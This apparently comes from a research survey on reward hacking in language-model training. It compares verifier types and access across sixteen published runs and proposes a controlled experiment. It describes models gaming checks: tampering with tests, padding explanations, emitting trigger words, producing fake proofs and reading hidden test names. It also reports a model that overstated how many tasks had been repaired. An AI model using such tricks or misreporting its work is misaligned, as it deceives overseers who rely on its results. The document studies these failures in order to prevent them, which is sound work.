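Access and the distinction are easy to confuse because they often go together. AlphaZero's rules engine defined success and was also sealed. Many coding agents face tests that only approximate the intent and also sit in a workspace the agent can change. A comparison between board games and coding agents would therefore seem to support both predictors. They make different predictions only in two of four possible cases:

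| Verifier | Example | Prediction from the distinction alone | Prediction from access alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining and sealed | A rules engine that accepts only legal moves | Little hacking | Little hacking |
| Defining and exposed | A proof checker whose context the model can change | Little hacking | Much hacking |
| Approximating and sealed | A few software tests on a separate machine | Much hacking | Little hacking |
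| Approximating and exposed | The same tests in the model's workspace | Much hacking | Much hacking |

If hacking occurs both when a model can access a verifier that defines success and when it cannot access one that only approximates intent, then neither access nor the type of verifier can replace the other as a predictor. Access would predict hacking that exploits the implementation gap, and the type of verifier would predict hacking that exploits the specification gap.

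*Reward Hacking Benchmark* measures the effect of access well but is poorly suited to measuring the effect of a weak specification. Most of the cheating it looks for, such as tampering or reading stray files, requires access. Its grader also recomputes answers on hidden data, which leaves less room for work that passes honestly but falls short of the intent. The 87.7% reduction came from partly sealing checks that still only approximated what people wanted, but given these limits it doesn't establish that access is the better predictor. The paired SLR-Bench training runs, which differed only in the checker, are closer to a test of the specification.

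## Whether the distinction predicts reward hacking across published results

By definition, a defining verifier has no specification gap, so no training run could show a policy exploiting one. A prediction that only repeated this definition would be worthless. The definition could also be used to dismiss any apparent counterexample. For instance, after the Lean prover in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* filled its training run with fake proofs, someone could say that its verifier had never really defined success.

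To avoid this, somebody has to classify each verifier without using the results, and then keep to that classification. The prediction also has to concern something the definition leaves open, such as whether hacking happens at all (since any verifier can have an implementation gap) or whether a repair can end it.

### A rule that uses only the task description

Classifying a verifier in advance requires only the task description. If an output could meet the written criterion exactly and still not be what the people who set the task asked for, the verifier approximates intent; otherwise, it defines success.

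A task's wording usually shows whether its verifier defines success or only approximates intent. "Prove this Lean statement" and "reach 13 using each number once" state the exact criterion to be checked. When the task is "Write a function that does what this description says," tests can check only a sample of the required behavior. Answer keys also approximate intent, because developers usually want sound reasoning as well as right answers.

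A verifier is exposed if the policy can edit files the check reads, add definitions to the context where the check runs, or write text a grading model reads. It is sealed if the policy can only submit moves or answers to fixed code. Some publications don't explain how well the check was isolated from programs the policy wrote, so their entry is "not stated". *Autonomous Research Agents* handles missing disclosures the same way in its table of research systems.

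The rule can't remove hindsight, because anyone who applies it to published cases already knows the outcomes. Two people might also disagree about some entries. In that survey, a second coder agreed less often on matters of interpretation, such as how autonomous a system was, than on whether its developers had released the code.

A training run qualifies for the comparison only if its researchers audited outputs of the kind that earned reward or reported how often the policy hacked. A smoothly rising reward isn't enough, because Moya and colleagues prove that a clean run and a hacked one can leave the same training record. This rule excludes AlphaZero, DeepSeek's mathematics training, and the boat in CoastRunners, whose behaviour OpenAI described without giving a rate. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 doesn't qualify because the evidence concerns the finished model, although Vamshi and Yang note that DeepSeek's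 own researchers reported the exploit.

### Sixteen training runs

The table covers sixteen runs or sets of runs that qualify. An asterisk means the researchers built the flaw or left it open on purpose.

| Task | Verifier | Access | Hack found? | Gap | Effect of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, against a fixed KataGo | Defining | Sealed | No | None | None needed |
| Sums, with "python" as a trigger word* | Defining | Sealed | Yes | Implementation | Accuracy of 85.6% with the exact checker, 0.6% with the flaw |
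| Lean proofs | Defining | Exposed | Yes | Implementation | Suspect proofs 69.6% of outputs before, 19.8% after |
| Countdown number puzzles* | Defining | Exposed | Yes, in 2 of 8 models | Implementation | Penalties for detected hacks preserved honest performance |
| Train puzzles | Approximating | Not stated | Yes | Specification | Reward gap of about 3.5 points, near zero with renamed trains |
| Short Python functions | Approximating | Not stated | Yes, at a steady rate | Specification | Less inflated reward, almost no gain in ability |
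| Mathematics, with an audit of the reasoning | Approximating | Not stated | Yes | Specification | 71% fewer miracle steps |
| Mathematics, answers checked by rules | Approximating | Sealed | No | None found | None tried |
| Digit sequences, only the last two checked* | Approximating | Sealed | Yes | Specification | 95.2% correct when auditors checked a quarter of passes |
| Mathematics, fine-tuned model as second checker | Approximating | Exposed | Yes | Implementation | No hack with rules alone |
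| Answers graded by Qwen2.5-72B | Approximating | Exposed | Yes | Implementation | A retrained judge accepted almost no empty answers |
| Medical and science rubrics | Approximating | Exposed | Yes | Both | A stronger grader made fewer errors, but the rubric's omissions remained |
| LeetCode problems* | Approximating | Exposed | Yes | Implementation | Almost no hacking without the flaw |
| OpenAI's coding run | Approximating | Exposed | Yes | Both | The two widespread exploits became rare |
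| The Qwen Team's software repairs | Approximating | Exposed | Yes | Both | Flagged passes 28.57% without a monitor, 0.56% with one |
| EleutherAI's coding problems* | Approximating | Exposed | Little or none | None found | None needed |

Hacks appeared in three of the four runs with defining verifiers and in ten of the twelve with approximating ones. This set of cases is too small and uneven to estimate how often each kind of verifier gets hacked. Excluding the five runs with deliberate flaws leaves only two runs with defining verifiers, and hacks appeared in one of them.

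**Defining and sealed.** The Go adversary's wins were all valid under the computer rules, even though, as Wang and colleagues put it, the adversaries "do not win by playing Go well". Sealing a verifier prevents tampering, but a model can still earn reward by exploiting a bug in it. In the sums example, the model that Egashira and colleagues trained couldn't tamper with the checker, but writing "python" was enough to earn the reward.

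**Defining and exposed.** Both of these verifiers were hacked, and in both cases the policy changed what was being checked. But even with the same verifier, the hacking rate depended heavily on the model. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and six of them ignored an open loophole. In a further experiment, they first showed small models 2,000 worked examples and varied the share that were hacks. Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate later levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples were hacks, and at around half when 10% or 20% were.

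In two runs, the verifier clearly approximated intent and was sealed off from the policy. Reward hacking occurred in one of the two. Three more runs may belong in this group, but their publications don't say enough about isolation to be sure. The hacks in all three needed no access to the checker, since a policy can list the labels of trains, misread a programming problem or guess an answer no matter how well the checker is protected.

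Whether a mathematics run appears free of reward hacking can depend on what the audit checks. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o check the final answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and found that the rule-based reward stayed close to GPT-4o's judgments. Mang and colleagues had people read the reasoning and found many correct answers with unsound steps behind them. Both findings can be correct, and the run Huang's group studied might have been classified as reward hacking if the group had audited the reasoning.

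Six of the seven runs in the **approximating and exposed** category had hacks; the exception was EleutherAI's models. Three of the six involved only an implementation gap, and the other three involved both gaps.

### One model and eight kinds of verifier

In most of these cases, the task, the model and the verifier all differ. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, kept the task and the model the same. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model against an exact verifier and seven kinds of degraded verifier, and computed the exact score of every output in every run.

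The task concerns *gates*, programs that allow or block an AI agent's requests. A gate checks ten features of a request, such as the tool, the user's role and whether the message contains a password, and applies the first matching rule. The model receives the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in a few sentences. A program then picks out the features cited in the explanation.

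There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can work through all of them to find out which features mattered. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever the other features are. It is a *minimal sufficient reason* if no feature can be dropped. The exact score combines two quantities:

precision = cited features that belong to some minimal reason ÷ all cited features

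recall = the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation cites

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Small penalties apply for long explanations and for naming the wrong decision. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, of which three mattered. Its recall was 1 and its precision was 3/8, so its exact score was 0.55. One degraded verifier, which checked only whether the cited features were sufficient, gave it a perfect 1. Adding irrelevant features cannot make a sufficient set insufficient, so that verifier couldn't detect padding.

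All the runs started from a model that scored 0.731 on gates it hadn't trained on. After 150 steps, the exact scores were as follows, with two numbers where the researchers ran two seeds:

| Verifier used in training | Exact score afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | Improved |
| Checks only that the cited features are sufficient | 0.667, 0.639 | Hacked by padding |
| Measures recall but not precision | 0.692 | Hacked by padding |
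| Checks only that the explanation names the right decision | 0.714 | Almost stopped learning |
| Misreads each feature at random, 5% of the time | 0.821 | Improved slightly less |
| The same, 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | Got worse |
| The same, 30% of the time | 0.641 | Got worse |
| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| Uses a copy of the gate with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | No clear harm |
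| Has a language model pick out the cited features | 0.865 | No clear harm |

The number of cited features rose above its starting range only under the two verifiers that ignored padding. With the sufficiency check, it rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations didn't get longer, so a monitor that tracked only their length would have missed the hack.

The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently. Nearly every explanation named the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all the outputs in a group got the same reward and the update had nothing to reinforce. The verifiers that misread 15% or 30% of the features lowered true performance about as much as the hacked ones did, but without giving the model a trick to learn. A fall in true performance therefore doesn't establish reward hacking by itself.

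### Predicting the damage from the verifier's rankings

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested each verifier on explanations they had written to be faithful, partial, padded or wrong. They measured its *selection error*, the chance that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. The verifier that checked only the decision had a selection error of 0.504 on the first set of test gates, which is about chance. They also recorded whether each verifier's scores were too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

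On gates like those used in training, these measurements fitted the later damage well:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

Damage is the drop in exact score compared with training on the exact verifier. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or about 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.204. An optimistic verifier does more harm for the same selection error because it rewards bad behaviour that the model can learn, whereas a pessimistic one mostly fails to reward good behaviour.

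The researchers fitted the formula after those runs had finished, so the close match isn't a successful forecast. They then repeated the experiment with different software, two models and several other changes. The sufficiency check did harm in all ten new runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage than pessimistic ones for the same selection error. But the damage was much smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. A weak starting model was barely damaged, but the same model was clearly damaged after better preparation, perhaps because it had more skill to lose or was better able to pad.

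All seven kinds of degraded verifier only approximated the true score, but the models learned to hack just two of them, so knowing that a verifier was approximate was a poor guide to whether hacking would follow. Selection error and optimism were more informative, but measuring them requires the true score of every test explanation, which for medical advice would mean paying experts. The test explanations must also include the kind of trick that the model will learn during training. Arunkumar and colleagues included padded explanations, and without them the sufficiency check would have looked much better.

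The experiment is also evidence that access is not the only predictor of reward hacking. Both hacked verifiers scored the explanations with fixed code that the model could not change. Removing precision from the specification was enough to produce the hack.

The verifier is "exact" in the sense that a computer can calculate its score without error, but that score may not measure what somebody wants. It defines success if the request is to maximise this particular score. If the request is for an explanation that cites only what mattered, the score is a compromise between precision and recall, and an explanation with a good deal of padding can still score fairly well. When the researchers tested their models on five real gates from public software, the padding model scored highest, at 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the two models trained on the exact verifier. The differences were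 within the margin of error, but the score did not expose the padding.

The evidence covers one type of task and models of about 4 billion parameters, and several verifiers had only one run in the original experiment. The finding that a language model was harmless as a reader comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about model graders in general.

### What the distinction predicts

The published cases give little support to the simplest hypothesis, that approximating verifiers get hacked and defining ones don't. The Lean prover had a defining verifier, yet about 70% of its outputs were suspect before the repair. Conversely, EleutherAI's models mostly failed to hack approximating verifiers with known loopholes. Some approximating verifiers also reward mistakes without making them more common, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found for short Python functions.

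A more modest hypothesis is that the distinction predicts which kind of hacking occurs and what a repair can achieve. The cases fit this well. All three hacks of defining verifiers used implementation gaps, and seven of the ten hacks of approximating verifiers involved a specification gap. The definitions guarantee part of this fit, but they don't guarantee that the classification would hold up, as it did. The people who set the task in the four defining cases never found a rewarded output that met the written criterion but did not satisfy their request.

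The evidence about repairs is more informative. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that reviewing a set of theorems can't fix a bug that lets proofs bypass Lean's kernel, and that restricting what a prover may write can't restore a missing hypothesis. The repairs in the table divide the same way. To fix the bugs behind its two widespread exploits, OpenAI only had to make sure the tests ran, which didn't require learning anything new about what users wanted from software. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced a weak medical grader with a strong one, grading errors became less common, but the rubric still barely penalised false statements.

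Fixing a specification often leaves another approximation in place. Renaming the trains stopped models from listing them by name, but a list of the trains' properties could still pass. The "hardened" Python tests replaced the original tests instead of adding to them, and for 313 of the 378 problems the two sets had no test in common. A program could pass the new tests and still fail an old one.

An approximating verifier can be repaired completely if someone can state the task's intent exactly. In the digit task, for example, checking every digit would close the gap. The class of the current verifier therefore predicts whether a repair needs new information about the intent, but not whether the repair can be complete.

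The third hypothesis is that access predicts hacking better than the distinction does. The table gives this some support, with hacks in eight of the nine exposed runs and two of the four sealed ones, both of which had deliberate flaws. But all three runs with unstated access had hacks that would have worked against a sealed verifier, as would the padding in the gate experiment. Access also has a circularity problem of its own, because a sealed verifier is by definition one that the policy can't tamper with. Considering access is still useful because it shows that a defining verifier may need protection, which somebody who looked only at the rules of Lean would have missed.

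Neither property predicts well how far hacking will spread. The highest rates occurred in the Lean, Countdown, LeetCode, digit and trigger-word runs, which include both kinds of verifier and both sealed and exposed ones. In each of those runs, one or a few tricks worked on a large share of the problems. The mistakes in short Python functions had little in common, and they didn't spread.

### Hacks that nobody looks for

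The cases in the table are a biased sample, and the biases run in different directions. Companies have reasons not to publish failures in their own training runs, which hides hacks. Researchers who study reward hacking choose settings where it is likely to occur, which makes hacks look more common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* observes that most coding experiments focus on exploits that leave visible traces, such as a rewritten test. Wrong programs that look like honest attempts get less attention.

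A more serious problem is that few researchers audit runs that seem to be going well. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training AI agents with collective rewards, suggests what they might find. The team audited its training environments before the run and used the agents' attempts to keep auditing them during it. It merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code. One public set of software tasks exposed the original repair through the project's history, and another returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Some fixes were for broken tasks rather than reward hacking. But a team that stopped after the first audit might have reported a run free of reward hacking.

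This bias affects the defining verifiers most. AlphaZero played millions of games under a sealed rules engine and probably never hacked its reward, but it isn't in the table because nobody published an audit. If such runs counted as clean, the defining verifiers would look much safer. But most board games are also sealed, so adding more of them would make the two explanations harder to separate.

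Audits after the fact also have an error rate, which *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes researchers can avoid only by designing the environment to include an opportunity to hack whose use a program can detect. For example, in Rajan (2026), *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, a model judged whether particular tests would block a known wrong solution. Running the tests settled 61 of its positive judgments, and 30 of those were wrong. The model also reported that seven faulty tasks had been repaired, when only one had.

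The rates in the table measure different things. The Lean figure counts proofs that a stricter program rejected, some of which may be legitimate. The figure for the Qwen Team's software repairs counts passes with suspicious behaviour, even if the repair works. The figure for the train puzzles is the gap between two average rewards. The runs therefore shouldn't be ranked by these numbers, and even the comparison of the highest rates is only rough.

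### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would vary the specification and the access independently while keeping the task the same. Sorting would work if the task were small enough, such as writing a function that sorts any list of up to five whole numbers from 0 to 4. There are 3,906 such lists, so a test suite can include all of them. That suite defines success, and even a program that stored all 3,906 answers should be rewarded. A suite with five of the lists only approximates the same intent.

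Researchers could train copies of one model under four conditions. The tests would be either the complete suite or the five lists, and they would run either on a protected machine or in a folder the model can edit. The researchers would need many related tasks, such as sorting in reverse or removing duplicates, so that a general trick could spread across them. In all four conditions, a separate protected copy of the complete suite would check every rewarded program, and a log would record any interference with the tests. Every run would then get the same audit, even if nothing looked wrong.

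The published cases suggest that the five-list runs with protected tests will produce wrong programs, and that the complete-suite runs with an editable test folder will produce tampering. If only the specification mattered, hacks would instead appear in the five-list runs whether or not the folder was editable, and not in the complete-suite runs; if only access mattered, they would appear in the editable runs with either suite. The published cases give much less guidance about runs that combine the five-list suite with an editable folder. Easy tampering might make wrong programs less common there, or both kinds of hack might become more common.

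Halfway through, the researchers could repair one weakness at a time. Replacing the five lists with the complete suite should end the first kind of hacking and leave the second, and moving the tests to a protected machine should do the reverse. If hacking continued after both repairs, that would suggest a bug in the harness or a habit the model had already learned.

A test of the distinction would need more than one model, since six of the eight models in the Countdown experiment ignored the loophole. It would also need more than one loophole of each kind, because a run without hacking might mean only that the particular loophole was hard to use. When *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in games, finished models won more often whenever they read a hidden solution, but bugs in a game's logic helped them in some games and hardly at all in others. The researchers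 should also publish their predictions before running the test, including which verifiers they count as defining.

The sorting experiment could establish causation, but not how often verifiers in commercial training have either weakness. It also depends on 3,906 test cases being enough to specify the intent fully. No complete test suite exists for medical advice, so the researchers would need doctors to audit a random sample of rewarded replies from every condition, without knowing which condition each reply came from.
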